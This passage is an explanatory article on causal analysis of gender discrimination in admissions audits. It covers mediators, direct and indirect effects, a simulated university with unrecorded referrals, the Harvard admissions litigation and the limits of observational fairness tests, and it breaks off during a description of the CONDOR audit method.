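# Hidden mediators in admissions data: when an audit of recorded features can miss gender discrimination

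## Causal graphs, mediators and the question an admissions audit asks

An admissions audit checks whether a university treats one group of applicants worse than another. The auditor usually works from the application records, which might hold each applicant's gender, department, test score and result. Suppose the admissions committee also gives weight to informal referrals that alumni or professors make in conversation, and that men receive more of these than women. Men then gain an advantage even if no committee member cares about gender, and the records don't include the referrals that produce it. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), a paper on explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, uses a similar example with unreported referrals.

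If the records include gender and the auditor compares men and women who match on the right other variables, an unrecorded referral often shows up as a gap that nothing in the data explains. A plain preference for men could produce the same gap, so the data do not show what caused it. In some situations, the referral produces no gap. To tell these situations apart, an auditor needs an account of which variables influence which, usually written as a causal graph.

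### The admissions process as a graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable may directly influence another. The arrows never form a loop. For the university with referrals, the graph consists of these paths:

- gender → department → admission
- gender → referral → admission
- gender → admission
- test score → admission

The direct arrow from gender to admission represents any response by the committee to gender itself. Drawing an arrow only allows for an influence, which may be zero. Omitting an arrow is the stronger assumption, as Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis*. This graph has no arrow from gender to test score or from test score to referral, so anyone who uses it assumes that gender does not affect scores and that high scorers attract no more referrals than low scorers. Either assumption could be false at a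 real university.

A *structural causal model* adds an equation to the graph for each variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and a random term for everything outside the graph. Plečko and Bareinboim give a small example with gender, department and admission. G is 1 for men and 0 for women, and D is 1 for a science department and 0 for arts and humanities. An applicant chooses science with probability 0.5 + λG, and the university admits the applicant with probability 0.1 + αG + βD. Here λ is men's extra tendency to apply to science, β is how much easier science is to get into, and α is the committee's response to gender. The *aggregate gap*, the difference between men's and women's overall admission rates, is α + λβ. With α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, the gap is 14 percentage points even though the committee ignores gender.

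Referrals add a similar term. If the probability of having a referral is ρ higher for men than for women, and a referral raises the probability of admission by γ, the aggregate gap becomes α + λβ + ργ. Test scores add nothing to the gap because men and women have the same average score in this graph.

### What holding a variable fixed does

Auditors hold a variable fixed by comparing applicants who share its value, such as men and women who applied to the same department. What this achieves depends on the variable's position in the graph.

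Department is a *mediator*, a variable through which one thing affects another. Comparing men and women within departments removes the term λβ from the gap, because that part of gender's influence acts through department choice. Referral is also a mediator, and if the records contained it, the auditor could compare men and women with the same referral status and remove ργ as well, which would leave α.

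A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables that makes them move together even though neither affects the other. For example, a good secondary school may improve both its pupils' test scores and their essays, so applicants with higher scores also tend to have better essays. Comparing pupils from the same school removes this misleading association. Holding a confounder fixed therefore corrects the comparison, whereas holding a mediator fixed removes part of the effect, although the numbers in the table can look identical in both cases.

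A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed distorts the relationship between them. Admission is a collider because test score and referral both affect it. In this example, scores and referrals are unrelated across the whole applicant pool. They are related among admitted students, because a student who got in with a low score probably had something else in their favour, such as a referral. An auditor who looks only at admitted students will therefore find that referred students tend to have lower scores, a pattern created by the selection. Holding department choice fixed can cause the same problem if some unrecorded factor influences both the choice and the admission decision.

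### Total, direct and indirect effects

Write Y(m) for the result an applicant would get as a man and Y(w) for the result the same applicant would get as a woman, with 1 for admission and 0 for rejection. E denotes the average over all applicants. The *total effect* of gender is the change in the admission rate if all applicants were men instead of women, including every change in departments and referrals that would follow:

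TE = E[Y(m)] − E[Y(w)]

Nothing in the graph influences gender, so no confounder distorts the comparison and the total effect equals the aggregate gap.

The direct effect leaves out what runs through the mediators. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the theory of causal graphs, and Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, took as a guide a US appeals court's test for employment discrimination: whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different sex and everything else had been the same. Let Z stand for the mediators, here department and referral, and Z(w) for the values they would take if the applicant were a woman. The *direct effect* is

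NDE = E[Y(m, Z(w))] − E[Y(w)]

In words, applicants keep the departments and referrals they would have as women, while the committee treats their applications as though men had sent them. The *indirect effect* reverses the arrangement:

NIE = E[Y(w, Z(m))] − E[Y(w)]

Now the committee treats everyone as a woman, but applicants choose departments and collect referrals as men do. Pearl calls these effects "natural" because each applicant's mediators have the values they would have without interference. A *controlled* direct effect instead sets the mediators to the same chosen values for everyone, as if the university sent every applicant to the mathematics department.

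The indirect effect is the gap that would remain if the committee could not learn an applicant's gender. Deleting names from the files would therefore leave the referral advantage intact.

In the additive model above, the direct effect, α, and the indirect effect, λβ + ργ, add up to the total effect, but this does not hold in general. Plečko and Bareinboim note that the same graph of gender, department and admission also fits a rule in which the chance of admission is 0.1 + βGD, so that science favours men and the other departments favour nobody. With β = 0.7 and λ = 0.2 as before, the total effect is 49 points, the direct effect 35 and the indirect effect zero. The other 14 points arise only when the committee treats applicants as men and they also choose departments as men do, so neither the direct nor the indirect effect includes them.

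"Direct" also means only "not through any mediator in the graph". If an auditor leaves out the referral node, the advantage from referrals is counted in the arrow from gender to admission, and the direct effect in the additive model becomes α + ργ. The university hasn't changed, but part of the indirect effect is now counted as direct, and a reader could easily mistake it for the committee's own preference for men.

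### Which paths count as discrimination

Some paths from gender to admission may be acceptable. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a variable *resolving* if gender influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, and uses department choice as its example. A decision that is not itself resolving exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if some chain of arrows leads from gender to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice is the only resolving variable, the paths are classified as follows.

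| Path from gender to admission | Share of the aggregate gap (additive model) | Does a resolving variable block it? |
|---|---|---|
| gender → department → admission | λβ | yes |
| gender → referral → admission | ργ | no |
| gender → admission | α | no |

The decision exhibits unresolved discrimination through the referral even when α is zero. The referral also exhibits it, because an arrow runs directly from gender to the referral. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend checking the inputs for unresolved discrimination first, and the standard remedy they describe is to use only inputs that are free of it, which would require the committee to stop counting referrals.

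The graph does not determine which variables are resolving. A university might argue that a referral carries real knowledge of the applicant and that the committee is right to use it. Anyone who accepts this argument must mark referral as resolving, which changes the verdict on that path even though the data stay the same. Conversely, a critic could argue that department choice is not resolving, for instance if women did not apply to a department because it had a reputation for treating them badly. Courts face the same kind of question. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court refused to let a company justify racial differences in promotion by a high-school diploma requirement, because the company had not shown that the jobs needed it.

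The definition also depends on whether a path exists, however weak, so a trivial referral advantage counts just as a large one does. An auditor has to look at the effects to judge the size of the problem. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion that uses only the recorded data can detect unresolved discrimination in general, so finding the paths takes knowledge from outside the records.

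### The committee, the model and the applicant pool

The graph so far describes the committee's past decisions. A university may also train a model on those decisions to screen new applicants, and auditing the model is different from auditing the committee. The model's prediction is a separate node, with arrows only from the model's inputs. Referral is not an input, so it has no arrow to the prediction. If gender is an input, however, training may give it some of the weight that referrals had in the committee's decisions. The advantage men got through referrals then becomes a direct effect of gender on the prediction. So finding that the model uses gender does not by itself show that the committee did.

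An audit may also examine how people come to apply. If a woman does not apply because nobody encouraged her to, she has no file, so comparing files will miss her. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, analyse a similar process in criminal justice, where police decide whom to arrest and prosecutors then decide whom to charge. They show that, under certain assumptions, researchers with data only on arrested people can still estimate discrimination in charging, even if the arrests were discriminatory. This estimate does not cover discrimination in the arrests. Similarly, a university's admissions committee can treat applicants even-handedly although the pool of applicants is badly skewed.

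### Whether gender can be a cause

All these definitions involve changing an applicant's gender, and some scholars doubt that the idea makes sense. One source of the doubt is the statistician Paul Holland's 1986 maxim, "no causation without manipulation". *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) explains that the maxim rules out race and gender as causes because no experimenter can assign them to a person.

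Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a deeper objection to the admissions graph itself. Separating a direct from an indirect effect requires *modularity*, which means that one arrow can be changed without changing the others. They deny that sex works like this. In their view, the fact that more men than women apply to mathematics is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, just as belief in the resurrection is part of what Catholicism is. Because such features are part of the category rather than effects of it, one cannot change the category while holding them fixed. They also think the direct effect only partly captures US employment law, which covers cases where sex was one of several motivating factors.

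The usual reply is to study how a decision-maker responds to a perceived trait, as Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. An experimenter cannot change an applicant's gender but can change the name on the file. *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* (2019) applies this approach to a hiring model by adding a separate variable for the committee's assumption about the applicant's sex, which one could hide, fix or randomise. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner adds that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait, so anything that happened to the applicant earlier counts as background.

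This reply justifies much ordinary auditing, but it also changes how an auditor should treat the referral. A professor recommends a male student before the committee opens the file. The referral therefore precedes the committee's perception of gender, and an auditor ought to compare applicants who have the same referral status. Gaebler and colleagues describe a close parallel. If prosecutors read witness statements that the researcher never sees, and white suspects' files contain such statements more often, the estimate of the prosecutors' response to race is biased. On this reading, the quantity of interest is α, and the ργ that the missing referral adds to the measured gap is an error. If the question is instead how being a man affects admission at this university, ργ is part of the answer.

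Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) reply in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that perceiving race often goes together with perceiving other features relevant to the decision. A committee member who takes an applicant for a woman may also read her plan to study engineering differently, in which case changing the applicant's name changes more than one thing. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) accept that categories like race and gender consist of many social and natural features, but still defend causal models. They treat the category as a coarser description of those features, much as "red" covers crimson and scarlet. Changing the category means changing some of those features, and the researcher has to state which features belong to it.

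The result can depend on that choice. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that defining an effect of race does not require holding all else equal. A researcher can compare people who are alike in every other respect, let their other traits differ as they do between the groups in society, or fix some traits and let the rest vary. In a reanalysis of a campaign experiment, Leavitt found that Hispanic voters favoured a Hispanic candidate when the other traits could differ, but found no such preference when all else was held equal. Leavitt extends the argument to other identity categories. In the admissions example, holding everything else equal, including referrals, gives α. Holding department fixed while letting referrals differ between men and women as they do in the applicant pool gives α + ργ, which is also what an auditor without referral data would measure in the additive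 model.

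## A simulated university where men receive more unreported referrals

Nobody can look up whether a real university discriminates, so nobody can check how often an audit of real universities is correct. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026), a paper on auditing decisions about people in different places, uses artificial cities for this reason. The researchers make the decision system fair in some cities and unfair in others, withhold this information from the audit, and count its correct verdicts.

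Frye and colleagues built a small version of such a test for admissions. They generated a "fair" and an "unfair" set of applicants. The unfair set adds referrals, which affect admission but do not appear in the recorded data. They used the two sets to try out asymmetric Shapley values, which divide a model's accuracy among its inputs. This method gave gender practically no credit in the fair set and clearly some in the unfair one. The paper's appendix lists the rules behind both sets, so anyone can calculate what an auditor of this university would find.

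### How the simulation generates applicants

Each applicant has a gender G (1 for men, 0 for women), a test score T, a department D (0 or 1) and a result Y (1 for admission). In the second data set, R is 1 for applicants with a referral and 0 for the rest. The simulation draws these values in order:

1. G is 1 with probability 1/2.
2. T follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for men and women alike.
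3. D is 1 with probability 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men.
4. R, in the second data set only, is 1 with probability 1/3 for women and 2/3 for men.
5. Y is 1 with a probability that depends on the score, the department and, in the second data set, the referral.

The paper prints these formulas for the last step:

- without referrals: P(Y = 1) = σ(T + 2D − 1)
- with referrals: P(Y = 1) = σ(T + 2D + 2R − 2)

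Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. It equals 50% at z = 0, 73% at z = 1 and 88% at z = 2. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), it equals 27% at z = −1.

Neither formula contains G, so this committee ignores gender, but it weighs referrals heavily. One referral adds 2 to z, as much as scoring two standard deviations higher on the test, and can raise an applicant's chance of admission from 27% to 73%.

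The constant drops from −1 to −2 when the formula includes referrals. Half of all applicants have a referral, so the term 2R averages 1, and lowering the constant by 1 offsets that average. The university admits half of its applicants in both data sets, and referrals change only which applicants get in. An applicant without a referral has a worse chance here than at the university where referrals play no role.

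The records contain gender, score, department and result. An auditor who receives them doesn't know that R exists.

### The admission rates, and a sign that does not fit

Frye and colleagues report that the simulated university admits 62% of men and 38% of women when there are no referrals, and 64% and 36% when there are. The overall gap grows only from 24 to 28 points, although men are twice as likely as women to have a referral, which is worth as much as two standard deviations of test score.

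The printed formulas do not produce these rates. The paper's text describes department 1, which most women choose, as more competitive, and attributes women's lower admission rate to this. But the formulas add 2 for applicants to department 1, which makes it easier to get into. As printed, they put women ahead, by 61.8% to 38.2% without referrals and by 54.6% to 45.4% with them. The first posted version and the later one contain the same formulas.

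Replacing D with 1 − D makes department 1 the harder one, to match the text. The formulas become σ(T − 2D + 1) without referrals and σ(T − 2D + 2R) with them. Swapping men's and women's probabilities of choosing department 1 would give the same overall rates, so the error could be in either the formulas or those probabilities. The figures below are this reference's own calculations from the corrected formulas and do not appear in the paper. They were computed by numerical integration because there is no simple formula for the average of σ over normally distributed scores.

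| | Without referrals | With referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women admitted, as the paper reports | 62% and 38% | 64% and 36% |
| Men and women admitted, recalculated | 61.8% and 38.2% | 66.1% and 33.9% |
| Aggregate gap, recalculated | 23.6 points | 32.2 points |
| Department 0, men and women admitted | 69.7% and 69.7% | 73.0% and 61.5% |
| Department 1, men and women admitted | 30.3% and 30.3% | 38.5% and 27.0% |
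| Gap within each department | 0 | 11.5 points |

The correction reproduces the paper's rates when there are no referrals, but with referrals its rate for each gender still differs from the paper's by about two points. The paper does not give the size of its data sets. Chance alone could easily move each rate by two points with around a thousand applicants, but this would be unlikely with ten thousand or more.

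So the aggregate gap probably changes somewhat more than the paper's rates suggest. An auditor who has only the overall rates still cannot tell whether referrals caused the change, because a stronger difference in department choice could have the same effect. Without any referrals, the overall rates would also be 66% and 34% if 91% of women chose department 1 and 91% of men chose department 0, instead of 80% of each.

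Admission rates within departments do distinguish the cases with and without referrals. Without referrals, men and women in the same department have equal chances, but with referrals men lead by 11.5 points in both departments. The aggregate gap rises by only 8.6 points because the part due to department choice shrinks from 23.6 to 20.7 points. This happens because referrals push many applicants close to certain admission or certain rejection, where the choice of department matters less.

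The sign in the printed formula changes which gender leads overall, but men lead by 11.5 points within each department in either version. Under the formula as printed, women are 9 points ahead overall even though men lead in both departments, so an auditor who looked only at the overall rates would suspect a bias against men. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), a paper on fairness audits in law, explains that a mediator such as department can produce this kind of reversal, known as Simpson's paradox.

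### Why the referral looks like a direct effect of gender

The gap within departments can be derived from the formulas. Take an applicant with a known score and department, and let s stand for T − 2D, the part of the corrected formula that the auditor can compute. The committee admits this applicant with probability σ(s + 2) if there is a referral and σ(s) if there isn't. The auditor doesn't know which of the two applies, so the records show an average, weighted by how common referrals are:

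- for men: P(Y = 1) = ⅔ σ(s + 2) + ⅓ σ(s)
- for women: P(Y = 1) = ⅓ σ(s + 2) + ⅔ σ(s)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the conditional gap, the difference between men and women who are alike on score and department:

gap = ⅓ [σ(s + 2) − σ(s)]

The factor ⅓ is ρ, the difference between men and women in the probability of having a referral, and the bracket is γ, what a referral adds to the chance of admission. This is the product ργ from the additive model, except that γ now varies from one applicant to another. Referrals matter most to borderline applicants:

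| Test score | Gap in department 0 | Gap in department 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12.7 points | 3.4 points |
| −1 | 15.4 points | 7.4 points |
| 0 | 12.7 points | 12.7 points |
| 1 | 7.4 points | 15.4 points |
| 2 | 3.4 points | 12.7 points |

Averaged over all scores, the gap comes to 11.5 points in each department.

The committee's formula has no G in it, but the two averages differ by gender. An analyst who models admission with the recorded variables therefore needs gender to predict the results well, and would naturally conclude that the committee prefers men. The usual tool, logistic regression, would give the analyst no reason to doubt this. It assumes that gender shifts the log-odds of admission, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of admission to the chance of rejection, by the same amount for everybody. Here the shift is between 0.52 and 0.62 for every possible applicant, so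 the records look almost exactly like those of a committee that adds a fixed bonus of about 0.6 to men's log-odds.

Suppose a second university has no referrals, but its committee rolls a die for each applicant and adds 2 to z for a man who rolls any number from one to four and for a woman who rolls a one or a two. This committee openly discriminates by gender, whereas the first may never have looked at an applicant's gender. Both universities have the same distribution of gender, score, department and result, so no analysis of these four columns can distinguish them, however many applicants there are.

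The dice are an example of a general rule about hidden variables, which *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (Evans, 2014) states for causal graphs of any size. The rule adds an arrow from each direct cause of a hidden variable to each of its direct effects, then deletes the arrows into the hidden variable. The new graph allows exactly the same distributions of the observed variables as the old one. In the admissions graph, the rule adds an arrow from gender to admission and deletes the arrow from gender to referral. The referral then has no causes and affects only admission, so it acts as pure chance in the admission decision, like the die.

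Ignoring department would mislead the auditor in the same way. In an example by Plečko and Bareinboim, applicants sue a college whose true admission rule gives gender no weight. The applicants' data scientists fit a model that includes gender but omits department choice, which makes the decisions look purely gender-based. The college can answer this charge because it records each applicant's department, but it couldn't use unrecorded referrals to do the same.

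The apparent direct effect therefore depends on which mediators the auditor holds fixed. At the simulated university with referrals, it is 32.2 points if the auditor holds neither department nor referral fixed, 11.5 points if only department is fixed, and zero if both are.

A reviewer of the paper by Frye and colleagues for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference objected to this dependence. The reviewer noted that gender has a direct effect only "as far as the model can tell", since the referral is unobserved. The example then seems to define fairness as the absence of any link between gender and admission outside the other recorded variables, which the reviewer found unsatisfactory. The objection is serious if auditors hold every recorded variable fixed, because a university could then pass the audit by recording its referrals. It is weaker if auditors hold fixed only the variables they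 accept as resolving. An auditor who does not accept referrals as a fair reason for admission would let them vary even if they were recorded, and would still find the 11.5 points.

### What the simulation leaves out

The derivation assumes that referrals depend only on gender, so the weights ⅔ and ⅓ are the same at every score and in both departments. Real professors presumably recommend strong students more often than weak ones, which would make the weights change with the score. The gap between matched applicants could then be larger than 15 points at some scores and vanish at others.

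Men and women also have the same distribution of scores. If women's scores averaged about 0.7 standard deviations higher, the admission rates within each department would be nearly equal, and the gap would appear only between men and women with the same score. If men's scores were higher, part of the male lead within departments would come from the scores.

The simulation also has no confounders: no unrecorded trait, such as the quality of an applicant's school, affects both the choice of department and the admission decision. If one did, men and women in the same department could differ in that trait, and the gap between them would no longer equal ργ.

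The simulation also starts with people who have applied, half of them men and half women, so it leaves out anyone who didn't apply because they lacked encouragement.

The recalculated rates are exact, as if the university had infinitely many applicants. In a sample of a thousand applicants, each department would have about a hundred of the less common gender. The margin of error for the gap would be about 10 points in a single department and about 7 points for the average of the two. Since the true gap is 11.5 points, an audit of one department in one year could easily miss it.

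## When recorded data reveal the referral effect and when they hide it

At the simulated university, unrecorded referrals left an 11.5-point gap between men and women in each department. Another university could have equally unfair referrals but show a gap in only some comparisons, or in none. Whether a gap appears depends on the other paths from gender to admission and on which variables the records contain. The examples below use round numbers and, except where they mention sample size, ignore chance variation.

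### Equal rates overall, unequal rates in each department

Suppose a university has two departments. The first admits 50% of applicants without a referral and 80% of those with one. The second admits 20% and 50%, respectively. The first department receives applications from 60% of the women and 40% of the men. Among applicants to each department, 20% of women and 40% of men have a referral.

The first department therefore admits 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56% of women and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 80% = 62% of men. The same calculation for the second department gives 26% for women and 32% for men.

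| | Women admitted | Men admitted | Men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First department | 56% | 62% | 6 points |
| Second department | 26% | 32% | 6 points |
| Whole university | 44% | 44% | 0 |

In the additive model, referrals add ργ = 0.2 × 30 = 6 points to men's admission rate. Department choice lowers it by the same amount, because men apply more often to the harder department. An auditor who looks only at the overall rates therefore finds no gender gap.

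Comparing men and women within departments is a simple *conditional independence test*. Admission and gender are conditionally independent given department if this equation holds for every department d:

P(Y = 1 | man, D = d) = P(Y = 1 | woman, D = d)

In the conditional test, the auditor checks whether the differences in the records are larger than chance would normally produce if the equation were true. An unconditional test does the same for the overall rates. Here only the conditional test can find the referral effect. At the usual 5% significance level, it would miss the 6-point gap about half the time with a thousand applicants, half of them women, and about one time in forty with four thousand.

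### A referral that acts through a recorded rating

Now suppose that admissions officers give every applicant a high or low rating, and that the committee sees only this rating. A referral raises the chance of a high rating from 40% to 80%. Half of the men and a quarter of the women have a referral, so 60% of men and 50% of women get a high rating. The committee admits 70% of applicants with a high rating and 10% of the rest, so it admits 46% of men and 40% of women.

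The referral can affect the decision only through the rating, so an auditor who holds the rating fixed removes the whole referral effect and finds a gap of exactly zero. The effect still shows in the overall rates and in the ratings, where men lead by 10 points. The auditor can find it by treating the rating as a decision and testing it for a gender gap, which follows the advice of Kilbertus and colleagues to check the inputs first.

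*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) uses the term *included-variable bias* for the error of holding such a variable fixed. One of its examples is the diploma requirement in *Griggs*. A statistical model that controlled for education would probably have shown a smaller racial disparity in hiring, even though the requirement itself was in dispute. The paper adds that this bias can conceal intent, since an employer may adopt a useless requirement to exclude a group.

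A rating of this kind was central to *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, a lawsuit accusing Harvard of discriminating against Asian American applicants. The case concerned race rather than gender, but the statistical problem is the same. Harvard's admissions officers gave applicants a "personal rating" for qualities such as courage and kindness. Among applicants in the top tenth by grades and test scores, 22.2% of Asian Americans received one of the two best personal ratings, compared with 29.6% of white applicants, according to the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019).

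The plaintiffs' expert, the economist Peter Arcidiacono, left the personal rating out of his admissions model because he believed that race affected it. Harvard's expert, David Card, included it, and his side could argue that it also reflects leadership, character and other qualities that the model would otherwise miss. The court wrote that a model should generally exclude variables that race affects, because they absorb part of race's effect, but that excluding them also discards relevant information.

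Arcidiacono's model showed a statistically significant disadvantage for Asian Americans and Card's did not, but the models differed in more than their treatment of the personal rating. *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2020) isolated the effect of including that rating. Being Asian American lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 1 percentage point on average when the model left the rating out, and by 0.54 points when the model included it. Both figures matter because Harvard admits only about 5% of these applicants. Arcidiacono and Kinsler had worked for the plaintiffs.

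Their evidence that race affected the rating is indirect. Asian Americans were slightly stronger than white applicants on the recorded characteristics that go with high personal ratings, but the officers gave them lower ratings. Alumni who interviewed applicants in person also rated Asian Americans more favourably than the officers did. This makes bias more plausible, but an unrecorded difference in the files could still explain part of the gap. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard because of its open use of race in admissions, and did not need to choose between the two models to do so.

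### Whether a referral is a permitted reason

Harvard's officers also rated the letters from applicants' teachers and school counsellors, which resemble referrals more closely. Among the academically strongest applicants, white students received high ratings for their letters 4 to 6 percentage points more often than Asian Americans. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts attributed the difference to some mix of real differences between applicants, differences between schools, and bias among teachers and counsellors, and considered bias among Harvard's officers unlikely. Because it thought the causes it had identified were beyond Harvard's control, it accepted that a model of admissions could hold these ratings fixed. Arcidiacono and colleagues also held them fixed, although they suspected the ratings were biased, and noted that doing so probably made their estimate of Asian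 Americans' disadvantage too small.

Holding the letters fixed is appropriate when auditing Harvard's staff, but not when testing whether equally able applicants have equal chances. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, gives a hiring example of a resolving variable. An employer who is barred from discriminating by country of origin may still require language skills, even though a person's origin influences those skills.

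The university's argument that referrals carry real knowledge is plausible, since a professor who has supervised a student for a year knows things that no test score shows. But referrals can be perfectly accurate and still put women at a disadvantage. In the rating example, suppose that half of the men and half of the women are strong applicants, and that professors recommend only strong ones. Since half of all men have a referral, every strong man has one. Only a quarter of women have one, so half of the strong women go without. The university admits 58% of applicants with a referral and 34% of those without:

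| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 58% | 46% |
| Other applicants | 34% | 34% |
| All applicants | 46% | 40% |

Every referral in this example is deserved, yet strong women are 12 percentage points less likely to get in than strong men. A missing referral misleads the committee because, among applicants without one, a third of the women but none of the men are strong.

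The university could reply that half of its male applicants but only a quarter of its female applicants are strong, and that every strong applicant has a referral. If so, it admits 58% of strong applicants and 34% of the others, regardless of gender, and the overall gap reflects a real difference in strength. Both accounts produce the same records. Even a complete list of referrals would not distinguish them, because in both cases half of the men and a quarter of the women have one. The auditor would need a measure of strength that does not depend on referrals.

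### Effects that cancel exactly

In the two-department example, department choice hid the referral effect in the total. Departments that respond to referrals in opposite ways can also hide it. Suppose both departments admit 50% of applicants without a referral, but the first admits 80% of those with one, while the second distrusts referrals and admits only 20%. Referrals are as common as before, and both sexes divide evenly between the departments. The first department then admits 62% of men and 56% of women, and the second admits 38% of men and 44% of women. The university admits 50% of each sex, and the direct effect averaged over departments is also zero.

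Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, point out that the natural direct effect is an average, so it can be zero when one department favours men and another favours women. A conditional independence test compares the sexes within each department, so it can still find the two biases. If the university recorded both departments as a single faculty, this comparison would be impossible and the recorded data would no longer reveal the biases.

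A committee could also offset the referral effect. In the first example, suppose the committee knows that women receive fewer referrals and raises every woman's chance of admission by 6 points. Then α is −6 and ργ is 6. The first department admits 62% of both sexes and the second 32%, so the conditional test shows no gender gap, although both gender and referrals still affect decisions. Among applicants to the first department without referrals, men have a 50% chance of admission and women have a 56% chance.

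Bhadane and colleagues describe a more extreme case, based on the logical operation *exclusive or*. Gender and department are each coded as 0 or 1, and a fair coin toss gives each applicant a third value of 0 or 1. The committee admits the applicant if an odd number of these three values are 1. Men and women in both departments then have a 50% chance of admission, so gender passes the independence test. Yet changing only an applicant's gender, while keeping the department and coin toss the same, would reverse the decision for every applicant.

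Suppose each file is equally likely to go to either of two readers. One admits only men to the first department and only women to the second, and the other does the opposite. Gender determines every decision, but before the files are assigned, men and women have the same chance of admission to each department. Someone who judges fairness by those chances could call the system fair, but an applicant rejected for being a woman would disagree. A record of who read each file would make both readers' discrimination obvious.

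For a university with no hidden common causes, Bhadane and colleagues compare four definitions of fairness, based on observed admission rates, the chances that would result from setting gender and department, individual outcomes, and the arrow from gender to admission. The definitions can disagree about a particular university, as they do about the two readers. But Bhadane and colleagues prove that the same sets of recorded data are compatible with each definition, so the records can't show that a university satisfies one definition but violates another. The same conditional independence test therefore works for all four. If the test finds a real gap, the university violates every definition, but a pass leaves fairness "undecidable" under all but the first.

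Unrecorded referrals alone could still produce such a gap. A department without female applicants passes the audit automatically, because there is nobody to compare with the men.

### Records without gender

If the records leave out gender, the auditor cannot make any of these comparisons. In the first example, with equal numbers of men and women, the first department admits 58.4% of its applicants and the second 29.6%. A university without referrals could have the same rates. Each applicant receives only one decision, so a group in which some have a 50% chance and others 80% looks the same as a group in which everyone has the average chance. In the rating example, the auditor would see only that the university admits applicants with high ratings more often than those with low ones.

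Universities may have good reasons for not collecting gender, and applicants may not want to disclose it. Kilbertus describes a cryptographic method, *secure multi-party computation*, in which several parties calculate a result from encrypted data that none of them can read. An outside body could use it to check a decision model for differences between men and women without learning any applicant's gender. This would allow the gender comparison again, but the audit would still have no data on referrals.

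### Different causes behind identical records

The two accounts of strong applicants show a general limit on what auditors can learn from records. A fairness criterion is *observational* if an auditor can calculate it from the joint distribution of the recorded variables. Overall gaps, conditional gaps and differences in error rates are all observational. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) presents two situations that most people would judge differently but that no criterion based on group membership, outcome and score can distinguish. In lending, the two situations work as follows.

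At the first bank, group membership influences whether people repay their loans, and repayment behaviour shapes their financial record. Group membership A is 1 or −1, and repayment Y is 1 for people who repay and −1 for those who do not. People in group 1 repay with probability 88%, and people in group −1 with probability 12%. The financial record X equals Y plus normally distributed noise. The most accurate score is X + A, so this bank gives people points for belonging to the favoured group.

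At the second bank, group membership influences wealth, and the chance of repayment depends only on wealth. So the best score is wealth itself, and adding group membership would not improve it.

Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth in each group to match that of X + A at the first bank. The log-odds of repayment are also twice the score at both banks. At the first, knowing a person's group puts the log-odds at 2A, and knowing their financial record adds 2X. At the second, the log-odds are twice the person's wealth. Adding the features to the data doesn't distinguish the banks, because wealth minus A at the second behaves exactly like the financial record at the first. Someone who saw the columns without knowing what they meant could draw either causal graph.

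Kilbertus and colleagues used this pair to prove their theorem about unresolved discrimination. If the auditor accepts wealth as a resolving variable, only the first bank's score has unresolved discrimination, because it uses group membership directly.

The example depends on exact numerical relationships. Many methods for learning causes from data assume *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only where the graph requires it, not because effects happen to cancel. With slightly different numbers, the two banks would produce different patterns of independence. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that observational data can reveal unresolved discrimination under certain established conditions, but argue that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors, such as when a score is the exact sum of two other columns.

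Assuming faithfulness does not help when referrals are unrecorded, because the simulated university and the one where the committee rolled a die produce the same records for any parameter values, even when no effects cancel. Yet an auditor who accepts referrals as a resolving variable would clear the first university and find discrimination at the second.

Similar problems occur in studies of real admissions. *The Physics GRE does not help applicants "stand out"* (2020) reported that scores on the physics GRE, a subject test, partly mediate the link between gender and admission to graduate physics programmes, with a "fraction of mediation" of 0.281. *On Policy Recommendations from Causal Inference in Physics Education Research* (2021) objected to the method behind such results. The method counts a test score as a mediator of undergraduate grades if grades predict it, but the score predicts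 grades just as well, so the correlation does not show which influences the other. This objection has less force for gender, which a test score cannot influence. But the fraction also does not account for whether the indirect and direct effects have opposite signs. In the two-department example, the same formula applied to the additive effects would give a fraction of 0.5 for department choice, although there is no overall gap to explain.

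### The CONDOR audit and its causal interpretation

Conditional and unconditional tests give an auditor more information together than either gives alone. A recent method called CONDOR, which Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, developed with colleagues, combines them. It is for auditors who have a ranking of people but cannot examine how someone produced it. For an admissions ranking, it would work as follows:

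1. Calculate how similar each pair of applicants is in recorded features, in gender and in rank.
2. Remove the part of the similarities in gender and rank that the features can predict, including through curved and other complicated relationships.
3. Measure the remaining association between gender and rank on a scale from 0 to 1.
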